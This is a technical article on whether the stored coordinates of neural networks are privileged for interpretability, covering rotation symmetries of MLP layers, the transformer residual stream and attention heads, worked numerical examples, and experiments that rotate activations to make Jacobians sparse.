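# Whether the parameter basis of a neural network is privileged for interpretability

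## What a privileged basis is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program called an optimiser changes these numbers in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. The result is a file of numbers in particular coordinates. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and they have to start from that file. Two files can hold quite different weights and still describe networks that give the same output for every input. It is an open question whether the coordinates in the file mean anything, or whether a rotated description of the same network would serve as well.

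### Weights, activations and coordinates

Most networks are a stack of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and usually passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the output list is a unit, or neuron. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed after training. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix sets how strongly unit $j$ of one layer affects unit $i$ of the next.

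*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. An instruction like y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight has meaning only through the two activations it connects. The axes of the activations determine what the rows and columns of the weight matrices are, which is why much of the evidence about weights is evidence about activations.

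A network's parameter vector lists all its weights, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A basis is a set of axes for describing points in a space. The native basis is the one in which the network is stored and trained, with one axis per unit for activations and one per weight for parameters. A rotation multiplies each point's coordinates by an orthogonal matrix $R$ (one with $R^\top R = I$), which changes the coordinates but preserves all lengths and angles.

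Researchers draw a random rotation uniformly from all rotations (Haar-random) and use it as a control, to see how a measurement comes out on arbitrary axes. They find an optimised rotation by searching for the $R$ that maximises some score, such as sparsity, the share of entries at or near zero. Either kind can be function-preserving, which means that it is inserted at one point in the network and undone at the next, so that every output stays the same.

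Two locations in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, come up often in this debate. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP hidden layer sits between the two weight matrices of the feed-forward block, and the nonlinearity acts on each of its units separately.

### Three claims under one word

A privileged basis is one that the architecture, the training or the learned content distinguishes from its rotations. Researchers usually cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) for the term, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined it nine months earlier.

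*Toy Models* starts with word embeddings, which have no privileged basis. A word embedding represents each word as a vector. Applying any invertible matrix $M$ to those vectors and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different axes, so there is no reason to study the original ones. A layer with an activation function does have a privileged basis. The function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those directions special and may encourage features to line up with them. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues add that features often fail to line up even in such a layer. They treat a privileged basis as only the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

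That definition is about architecture. People also use "privileged" to make at least two other claims, and the three need different evidence.

The architectural claim is that some operation in the network treats the native axes differently from rotated ones, which can be checked by reading the code. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations act on bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information within a byte. The operation is usually a function applied to each unit separately, but *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes the standard basis as one instance of a more general effect, in which the choice of functions in a network privileges a basis. For transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues listed tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the only vectors with a privileged basis, which excludes the residual stream.

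The training claim is that the axes of a trained network recur or carry content. Testing it requires measurement, because the network's code can't settle it. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separates convergence from content. An axis converges if it reappears in independently trained networks, which a researcher can check without knowing what the axis means. An axis has content if it aligns with an interpretable property such as sentiment or grammatical number. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls the expectation that axes recur the convergent basis hypothesis. Under the rival arbitrary basis hypothesis, two networks may reach similar geometry with arbitrarily rotated axes.

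Training can favour particular axes even when the architecture does not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines extreme values that occur in particular coordinates of the residual stream, although the architecture gives little reason to expect them there. It tentatively attributes them to the optimiser.

The readability claim is that the native axes are the easiest ones for people to understand. *Coordinate free interpretability theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a privileged basis this way, as a preferred linear transformation for interpretability, and gives the choice of architecture as the usual reason to expect one. But an operation that acts on each unit separately doesn't guarantee that people can understand the units.

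The evidence on readability has shifted since 2022, when *Toy Models* described clean neurons as rare in large language models. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new, larger set of directions and describe each activation vector with a few of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) studies transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for whole MLP layers, and finds that many of their features closely match a single MLP neuron. These features supply over half of the activations in late layers. Both results concern MLP activations, where the architectural claim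 holds anyway. They are not evidence that single weights or the axes of the residual stream are readable.

### Why a privileged axis can have mixed contents

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. (A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic.) The axis of a polysemantic neuron is not necessarily arbitrary.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint activation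 of its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU at the output can filter out small errors, so the benefit of representing the extra features outweighs the interference.

That network had no privileged basis in its two-dimensional layer, and one could turn the pentagon to any angle. They then applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes its axes special by architecture, and trained networks with ten features and five hidden units. The outcome depended on how often each feature was present:

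| How often each feature is present | What the five hidden units hold |
| --- | --- |
| about 50% or more | one feature each |
| about 20% to 50% | three units hold one feature each; two units share three more in a kind of binary code |
| about 5% to 8% | eight features, with every unit polysemantic |

Only the data differ between rows. The architecture is the same, and the ReLU always acts on the same five axes. Even among the mixed units, features correspond to particular sets of units, whereas a random rotation of the layer would generally spread each feature over all five.

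These cases are hand-picked, since the figures come from the best of a thousand training runs at each setting. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help the toy network do its task, and the trained network bypasses it where possible. Another network, whose task of computing absolute values requires the ReLU, showed the same shift from clean to mixed neurons, with both kinds present at intermediate settings.

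De Varda and colleagues also argue that a unit in a full-sized language model can code for several things at once and still favour particular information more than a random combination of all the units would. To test whether a basis is privileged, we should therefore compare it with a random rotation. Requiring each unit to have only one meaning is a much stricter standard, which a privileged axis can fail.

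### From activations to weights

Rotating a layer's activations changes the weights on either side of it. The simplest case, which Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, also use, is a network of two layers with no nonlinearity, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Insert a rotation after the first layer and its inverse before the second:

$$f(x) = (W_2 R^\top)(R W_1)\,x$$

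Since $R^\top R = I$, the function is unchanged. The stored matrices are now $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$. Each row of $RW_1$ is a linear combination of the rows of $W_1$, and each column of $W_2R^\top$ is a linear combination of the columns of $W_2$. The same coefficients apply to every entry in a given row or column, so one weight cannot be adjusted by itself.

Here it is with numbers. Take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

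where $R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. The new matrices, to two decimals, are

$$RW_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & -2.83 \\ 1.41 & 2.83 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & 2.12 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$ the original network has hidden activations $(2, 4)$ and output $(6, 4)$. The rotated network has hidden activations $(-1.41, 4.24)$, and its output is again $(6, 4)$. The same holds for every input, because the two matrices multiply to

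$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

in both versions. Yet all four weights that were zero have become nonzero.

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. For a linear layer, this is the weight matrix, so the rotation in the example changes the Jacobian of each layer but not that of the whole network.

With a ReLU between the two layers, the original network still outputs $(6, 4)$, since both of its hidden activations are positive. In the rotated network, the ReLU turns $-1.41$ into 0, and the output becomes $(9, 3)$. This rotation now changes the output because the ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately.

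Rotating the activations also rotates the parameter vector, but in a very restricted way. Listed row by row, the original weights are $(2, 0, 0, 4, 3, 0, 0, 1)$ and the rotated ones are $(1.41, -2.83, 1.41, 2.83, 2.12, 2.12, -0.71, 0.71)$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{30}$. A single angle determines this rotation, whereas an arbitrary rotation in eight dimensions requires 28 angles. Most eight-dimensional rotations would mix first-layer weights with second-layer weights and change the function the network computes.

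In real networks, rotating all the weights takes a far larger matrix than rotating the activations. The 200-million-parameter transformer of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah has a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, so rotating that stream takes a matrix with about 1.6 million entries. Rotating a vector of 125 million weights would take a matrix with 125 million rows and 125 million columns. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) calls this computationally infeasible and instead combines repeated shuffles of the weights with small rotations.

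Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, distinguish rotations of the parameters by scope. A global rotation mixes the entire parameter vector, and a layer-wise rotation mixes only the weights within each layer. Narrower rotations mix only the weights that leave one input neuron or arrive at one output neuron. The network still computes with its weights in the native basis, and only the optimiser works in rotated coordinates. These experiments therefore test whether training depends on the coordinates. Function-preserving rotations of the activations test the separate question of whether a trained network can be described equally well in rotated coordinates.

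### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Much interpretability work looks at one coordinate at a time, for instance by ranking neurons by importance or weights by size. Someone who read the original file of the small linear network this way would find that half of its eight weights do nothing and that each hidden unit responds to exactly one input. In the rotated file, which computes the same function, they would find that every weight does something and that both hidden units respond to both inputs.

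De Varda and colleagues argue that if the coordinates are privileged, analysing single neurons is justified, and standard comparisons between networks that use only distances miss real structure, because rotation doesn't change distances. They add that if the coordinates are fully arbitrary, single neurons reveal nothing that a random direction would not. A ranking of single weights or neurons then describes the storage format rather than the computation.

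## Which rotations leave a network's function unchanged

A two-layer linear network computes the same function when its hidden activations are rotated and its weights are adjusted to match, but a ReLU between the layers breaks this. Transformers have both linear and nonlinear parts, so which rotations leave the function unchanged depends on the component. Every change of basis below acts on activations, not on the parameter vector as a whole.

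### Absorbing a rotation and merely inserting one

Suppose a layer computes $\phi(W_1x)$, where $\phi$ is its nonlinearity, and the next layer multiplies the result by $W_2$. To describe the hidden activations in rotated coordinates, insert $R^\top R$ between the two:

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x) = (W_2R^\top)\,\bigl(R\,\phi(W_1x)\bigr)$$

Multiplying $R^\top$ into the second matrix gives $W_2R^\top$ and leaves $R$ between that matrix and the nonlinearity. If $\phi$ commutes with $R$, meaning that $\phi(Rz)=R\,\phi(z)$ for every $z$, then $R$ can move to the other side of the nonlinearity and multiply the first matrix, giving $RW_1$. The resulting network has the same architecture and size but different weights.

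If $\phi$ does not commute with $R$, the equation still holds, but $R$ remains as an extra matrix. Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, work through both cases and note that the extra matrix permanently increases memory use and computation. For 4,096 hidden units, it has nearly 17 million entries. A researcher can therefore describe any layer of any network in rotated coordinates, but only a rotation that can be absorbed into the weights shows that the architecture treats both sets of axes alike.

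### Linear layers and MLP hidden layers

Between two linear layers, rotations are only a special case of the transformations that leave the function unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) replaces $R$ with any invertible matrix $G$, and $R^\top$ with $G^{-1}$. Since $G$ can stretch and shear as well as rotate, the lengths of the hidden activations and the angles between them can change while the function stays the same.

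A ReLU layer is much more restrictive. Take a quarter turn and the vector $x=(1,2)$:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2,1)=(0,1),\qquad R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=(-2,1)$$

A 90-degree rotation of two hidden units swaps them and flips the sign of one. The next layer can undo the swap, but the sign flip makes a positive value negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

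Tanh is an older nonlinearity that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output, so a quarter turn gives $(-0.96, 0.76)$ whether it is applied before or after tanh. The order does matter for a turn of 45 degrees. Rotating first gives $(-0.61, 0.97)$, while rotating afterwards gives $(-0.14, 1.22)$, and no tanh unit can output 1.22.

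Zhao and colleagues list the changes to the weights that preserve a network's function. If every unit applies the same function, one can reorder the units. With tanh, one can also flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Among the changes allowed for ReLU, only the reorderings are rotations. The architecture therefore fixes the set of axes, but not their order or the scale along each one. Rescaling can turn a weight of 0.01 into 100 without changing the function, even though the weight's row belongs to a privileged axis.

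Many current language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, in which each hidden value is the product of two terms. Only one of these terms passes through a nonlinearity. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that one can rescale the other term separately in each unit and compensate in the outgoing weights. But the two terms are still multiplied within each unit, so one cannot mix units without changing the network's function.

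These rules have to hold for all inputs at once. Zhao and colleagues show that for a single input, and a nonlinearity whose output is never the zero vector, one can apply any invertible matrix before the nonlinearity and restore the original output by adjusting the next layer. But the adjustment depends on the input, so it doesn't yield an equivalent network.

Proofs from the early 1990s show that, under known conditions, tanh networks have no extra symmetries beyond those already listed. ReLU networks do have extra symmetries. For example, a unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$ outputs zero everywhere both for $a=0,b=0$ and for $a=0,b=-1$, but no reordering or positive rescaling connects the two. In two-layer ReLU networks, extra symmetries occur only in degenerate cases, such as when two units switch on at exactly the same boundary. Zhao and colleagues summarise experiments on deeper ReLU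 networks, which found that extra symmetries become less likely with width and more likely with depth.

### The residual stream

An MLP block reads the residual stream through one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes back through another, $W_{\text{out}}$. Rotating the stream means replacing $x$ with $Rx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$. The updated stream is then

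$$Rx + RW_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}R^\top Rx) = R\bigl(x+W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x)\bigr)$$

Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) stress in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that $R$ doesn't have to commute with the nonlinearity here. It cancels before the nonlinearity and is applied again after it. The MLP's hidden units therefore receive the same inputs as before, and their privileged axes don't change. The matrices through which attention blocks read and write also absorb the rotation, as do the embedding and output matrices at the two ends of the network.

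The remaining step is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so normalising before or after the rotation gives the same result. A general invertible matrix changes lengths, so only rotations of the stream leave the network's function unchanged.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which singles out the native axes. But the scales form a diagonal matrix applied directly before $W_{\text{in}}$, so one can fold them into $W_{\text{in}}$. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that any rotation of the stream then leaves the network's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that the rotation matrix can be replaced by a rectangular one with more rows than columns,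 which widens the stream without changing the function.

The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. For example, the vector $(3,1)$ has mean 2, so centring gives $(1,-1)$, and rotating that by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 2.83)$, and centring that gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The two results differ in both direction and length.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. This singles out one direction, but not any neuron's axis, since the direction makes the same angle with all of them. Rotations that keep it fixed still commute with the centring. Ashkboos and colleagues also show how to remove this restriction. Centring is linear, so they fold it into the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream, which leaves an RMSNorm network with the same outputs.

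Every layer must share the same rotation, because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and the sum makes sense only if both terms are in the same coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block because the activations at different blocks were not aligned. To do this, they had to add a matrix to each skip connection, and no stored weight can absorb it.

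### Inside an attention head

An attention head decides how much each token should draw on each other token. From the stream vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$ at two positions it computes a query $W_Qx_m$ and a key $W_Kx_n$, and their dot product is the attention score:

$$(W_Qx_m)^\top(W_Kx_n)=x_m^\top\,W_Q^\top W_K\,x_n$$

An attention head's scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. For any invertible $G$, replacing $W_K$ with $GW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(G^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves this product unchanged. The head then averages the value vectors $W_Vx_n$, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Because averaging is linear, only the product $W_OW_V$ affects the output, so one can also replace $W_V$ with $HW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OH^{-1}$ for any invertible $H$. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that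 these changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of basic attention, except on a negligible set of weights. Someone who interprets a single coordinate of a query vector is therefore interpreting an arbitrary choice of basis that has no effect on the head's output.

The method of telling the network where each token stands can reduce this freedom. Tran and colleagues compare two methods. Sinusoidal encodings add a position-dependent vector to the input before attention starts, which changes nothing in the argument above. Rotary encodings (RoPE), the common choice in current language models, split the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with position, at a different speed for each pair. This puts a rotation $\Theta_{n-m}$ between the two matrices:

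$$x_m^\top\,W_Q^\top\,\Theta_{n-m}\,W_K\,x_n$$

With RoPE, $G$ has to commute with $\Theta_{n-m}$ for every distance between tokens. Tran and colleagues show that only matrices that rotate and scale within each pair of coordinates do this. RoPE thus privileges a set of two-dimensional planes, but no particular axes inside them. The value-output product doesn't contain $\Theta$, so RoPE doesn't restrict its symmetries.

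Grouped-query attention, another common design, lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in a group must then share one value rotation. This leaves fewer rotations to choose independently but doesn't privilege any axis.

The number of free angles gives an idea of how unequal these rules are. A rotation in $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ independent angles. Consider a transformer with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 16,384 hidden units in each MLP and 128 dimensions in each head:

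| Place | Angles of a general rotation | Angles the weights can absorb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with scales folded in | 8,386,560 | 8,386,560, shared by all layers |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with scales folded in but centring left in place | 8,386,560 | 8,382,465, shared by all layers |
| MLP hidden layer | 134,209,536 | 0 (reordering only) |
| Queries and keys of one head, without RoPE | 8,128 | 8,128 |
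| Queries and keys of one head, with RoPE | 8,128 | 64 |
| Values and outputs of one head | 8,128 | 8,128 |

### The argument for coordinate-free interpretability

John Wentworth argued that interpretability should not depend on a network's stored coordinates. He treats a network as a sequence of activation states with $x_{i+1}=f_i(x_i)$. Any reversible map $g_i$ gives another description of a state, $x_i'=g_i(x_i)$, as long as the next layer's function undoes the map. He concluded that an interpretability tool should assign the same meaning to the same structure whichever description it receives.

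Wentworth's $g_i$ can be a rotation, but it can also be nonlinear, such as a change to polar coordinates. Near any single input, one can choose coordinates that turn a layer's Jacobian into any other matrix of the same shape and rank, so rank is the only local property that all these coordinate changes preserve. Rank is still informative, because a layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers through a 22-number summary does so in all coordinates. The only other preserved structure he found is topological, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a circle or a line.

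The allowed changes of coordinates do not preserve sparsity. Some choice of coordinates makes every layer sparse, so finding sparsity would reveal nothing about the network. Wentworth regarded this as a sign that the framework allowed too many changes, because he expected sparsity to play a big role in any working theory. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would make a bit less than half of interpretability possible. He looked for a principled way to restrict the allowed changes, based on structure in the data, the training process, or the random distribution of initial weights. He favoured the last of these, which would exclude coordinate systems that a tiny change in the weights could invalidate.

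Commenters replied that the architecture already restricts the changes of coordinates, because activation functions such as ReLU pick out the native axes. The response was that ReLU selects a basis only if the changes are limited to linear ones, and Wentworth had also allowed nonlinear ones. Another commenter proposed allowing only changes that leave the layers as ordinary network layers. This is close to requiring absorption, and it means the rules for each component apply again. The same commenter warned that the uniqueness results for ReLU networks exclude a set of degenerate networks, and that training may push real networks close to that set, as the ease of pruning them suggests.

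The ReLU objection is stronger than that exchange suggests. In native coordinates, the Jacobian of the ReLU step is diagonal for every input, with a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one. After a general rotation, it is a full matrix that varies with the input. Apart from reordering and rescaling, the native basis is the only linear basis in which all these Jacobians are diagonal. Wentworth's local argument does not account for this because it allows different coordinates around each input. One may still prefer to describe an MLP layer in rotated coordinates, but the nonlinearity then becomes far more complicated to describe.

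Where a change of coordinates leaves a network's function unchanged, it is reasonable to expect that it also leaves the results of interpretability tools unchanged. Kim tested whether common tools meet this standard. He multiplied an attention head's query weights by $c$ and divided its key weights by $c$. The outputs stayed the same, but the gradients (the derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights) were divided by $c$ for the queries and multiplied by $c$ for the keys. Engineers often use the size of such gradients to judge which heads matter. Kim proved that suitable factors can produce any ranking of the heads. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling had a median overlap of one in three. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, two equivalent versions of one model lost partly different heads, and their accuracy afterwards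 was 50.92% and 94.84% on a task with two possible answers.

Some scores don't fail in this way. Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function, and multiplying each weight by its own gradient cancels the rescaling. A researcher can also work directly with the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterises heads by quantities that don't depend on the basis inside the head. The products' rows and columns are still in residual-stream coordinates, so rotating the stream changes their individual entries but not their singular values.

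In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of notes, the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers a more ambitious conclusion, that single units don't represent anything. Factor analysis has a similar problem, because the data can't distinguish a set of hidden factors from its rotations. If neural networks share this problem, a network in which unit 37 responds to a particular grandmother's face has an equivalent in which no single unit does, so it would be luck that one unit responds to the face.

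Under the symmetry rules, this argument works for the residual stream, for values and, without RoPE, for queries and keys. It generally fails for a ReLU hidden layer, because the equivalent networks of the same shape differ only in the order and scale of their units, so if one has a unit for the face, the others do too.

The word "luck" is too strong even where the symmetry is complete. A symmetry means that the function does not determine the basis, but training may still favour one. Kim's measurements give an example that involves scale rather than rotation. Multiplying the query weights by any positive factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Yet in eight public models, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices all lay between 0.837 and 1.077. Kim takes the imbalance as proof that the coordinates are already arbitrary, but such a narrow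 range looks more like evidence that initialisation or training keeps the scales close to balance.

### Activation functions without preferred axes

The privilege of the MLP hidden layer comes from a design decision, and one can design it away. A radial activation multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length:

$$\phi(z)=f(\lVert z\rVert)\,z$$

A radial activation $\phi(z) = f(\lVert z\rVert)\,z$ rescales a vector by a factor that depends only on its length. A rotation doesn't change that length, so it commutes with $\phi$, and the weights on either side can absorb it without changing the network's function. RMSNorm without its learned scales has this form, with $f$ inversely proportional to the length. The weights of a network with radial activations are stored by hidden unit, but the architecture gives no reason to study those units rather than other directions.

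Radial activations reduce a network's expressive power. Ning and Rangaraju explain that a radial activation only moves a vector along its own line, so the activations never leave the subspace that the weight matrix can reach. A layer with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units uses at most 100 dimensions, or 101 with a constant term. The other units add no capacity, whereas extra units in a ReLU layer keep adding it.

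They therefore split the hidden space into two perpendicular subspaces and rescale each part by its own factor, which depends on the lengths of both parts. This roughly doubles the usable width, to 202 dimensions in the example. Rotations within either subspace still leave the network's function unchanged, but rotations that mix the two do not, so the architecture now privileges a pair of subspaces.

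Ning and Rangaraju tried this in VGG-16, an image classifier, on a standard set of small images. They also had to replace other parts that depend on the choice of axes, such as max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate separately. Accuracy was 4.52% below that of a ReLU version, but rotating before pruning let them remove more of the network. The two versions also differed in normalisation, pooling, initialisation and optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function. Networks like this one could serve as a control in interpretability research. If features still lined up with single units inside one of the subspaces, the activation function could not be the reason, and the optimiser would be the most plausible one.

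## Rotations chosen to make a network sparse, and layers that respond differently

Rotating the hidden activations of a small linear network by 45 degrees made all four of its zero weights nonzero. Someone who had only the rotated weights could rotate the coordinates until the zeros came back. In August 2022, Garrett Baker proposed trying this on trained networks in a LessWrong post called *Taking the parameters which seem to matter and rotating them until they don't*.

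Baker complained that networks are non-local, meaning that a small change to one layer's activations changes a large part of the next layer's. This makes it hard to trace a circuit (a small part of a network that does one particular job). Baker hoped to find coordinates in which each activation would affect only a few others, and described this as finding the basis the network "is thinking in".

The post and its comments are informal, and their results are preliminary. Two people rotated networks and saw opposite patterns across the layers. They rotated activations, which changes the rows and columns of the weight matrices. They did not rotate the parameter vector as a whole, so their results are not direct evidence of whether single weights are privileged.

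### How the search works

Baker used a fully connected network with three weight matrices that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits:

$$f(x)=M_3\,\phi\bigl(M_2\,\phi(M_1x)\bigr)$$

The method goes through the network from the input to the output and picks one rotation per layer:

1. Take the Jacobian $J_1$ of the first layer, $\phi(M_1x)$, at some input. Choose $R_1$ so that $R_1J_1$ is as sparse as possible.
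2. Undo $R_1$ just before the second matrix, which becomes $M_2R_1^\top$. Take the Jacobian $J_2$ of this layer with respect to the rotated activations, and choose $R_2$ so that $R_2J_2$ is as sparse as possible.
3. Do the same with the last layer, $M_3R_2^\top$, to get $R_3$.

Baker started from the input because pixels already form a meaningful basis. For example, finding a line in the bottom right of an image doesn't require the pixels in the top left. The thread also mentions the option of starting from the output and working backwards, but gives no details.

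To search over rotations by gradient descent, Baker needed a way to adjust a matrix freely and still end up with a rotation. For any square matrix $B$, the difference $B-B^\top$ is antisymmetric, which means that entries mirrored across the diagonal are opposite, and the matrix exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is always a rotation:

$$R=\exp(B-B^\top)$$

In two dimensions, a $B$ whose only nonzero entry is $-\theta$ in the top right corner gives a rotation by $\theta$. Gradient descent then changes the entries of $B$ with a learning rate of 0.0001.

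One commenter asked whether this just moves the complexity from the weight matrix into the rotation matrix. The reply was that the rotation is computed only once and is like a translation from assembly code into Python, so someone who has the Python script can understand the program without studying the translation. This is only partly convincing. $R_1J_1$ includes the rotation, so if it is sparse, no complexity is hidden at the input where Baker computed it. But $R_1$ comes after the nonlinearity, so the weights before the nonlinearity can't absorb it, and the same rotation may give a dense Jacobian at another input.

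### The sparsity score

Baker measured sparsity with

$$\mathrm{Sparsity}(A)=-\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{|a_{ij}|+0.1}$$

Despite the name, a lower score means a sparser matrix. An entry of zero contributes −10, and an entry of 1 contributes about −0.9. Take the two-by-two identity matrix and the same matrix rotated by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}:\quad -\frac{2}{1.1}-\frac{2}{0.1}\approx-21.8$$

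$$\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}:\quad -\frac{4}{0.81}\approx-5.0$$

Gradient descent on this score would therefore turn the second matrix back towards the first.

A commenter asked why Baker had not used a standard norm. Baker answered that this score had produced more zeros in practice, and that other norms also give good scores to numbers that are merely small. The score does favor zeros, since reducing an entry from 0.1 to 0 improves it by 5, whereas reducing one from 1 to 0.9 improves it by 0.09. The sum of absolute values would reward both changes equally, and the sum of squares would be useless because no rotation changes it.

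Because of the constant 0.1, the score depends on the overall size of the matrix. Dividing both matrices above by 100 changes their scores to −38.2 and −37.4. The rotated one then looks sparser than the full-sized identity did, and the rotation barely changes the score. Baker's plots show normalised Jacobians, but the posted formulas apply the score to the raw ones. For a single layer, this is easy to fix by rescaling the Jacobian to a standard size before searching, since rotations preserve the sum of squares.

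The same difficulty arose in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, where Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) learned larger sets of directions that make the Jacobians of MLP blocks sparse. They measured sparsity by counting how many entries exceeded a threshold. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a block would appear to become sparser if its output merely shrank during training. Stretching the activations along one direction could also change the count.

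Scale also explains why Baker searched only over rotations and not all invertible matrices, which another commenter had asked about. If the search could change the scale of the Jacobian, it could shrink every entry towards zero and score nearly −10 on each, whatever the network's structure. Baker told a different commenter that other invertible transformations would work if normalised, and mentioned possibly trying them later.

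### Opposite patterns in two experiments

A commenter called CRG had tried something similar on two transformers. One was CLIP ViT-B, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the other was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. CRG rotated all the matrices connected to the residual stream, using the singular vectors of the embedding matrix. This seemed to make the weights sparser near the first layer, and the effect shrank in deeper layers. It was much weaker in GPT-J.

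Baker replied that preliminary results from the MNIST network showed the opposite. The search could barely make the first and last layers sparser, but the middle layer changed drastically. For the last layer, the search returned the identity matrix, which means no rotation.

In Baker's network, the optimised rotation left the first and last layers alone. No published experiment appears to show the reverse, with a middle layer left alone while its neighbours change. The nearest negative result is about whole networks. *The Local Interaction Basis*, a later attempt to learn a better basis, made the interactions between layers of GPT2-small no sparser than a standard statistical rotation did.

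| | CRG | Baker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | CLIP ViT-B and GPT-J | a three-layer MNIST classifier |
| What rotates | the residual stream, with one rotation for all layers | the activations after each layer, with a separate rotation for each |
| How the rotation is chosen | singular vectors of the embedding matrix | gradient descent on the sparsity score |
| Where sparsity is measured | the weights | the Jacobian |
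| Largest change | near the first layer | the middle layer |

With this many differences, the two results don't contradict each other. The most important difference is probably how each of them chose the rotation. The embedding matrix $W_E$ converts tokens, or patches of an image, into vectors in the residual stream. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W_E=U\Sigma V^\top$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the stream, ordered by how strongly the embedding uses them. $V$ is therefore a fixed rotation, and its derivation involves no other layer of the network.

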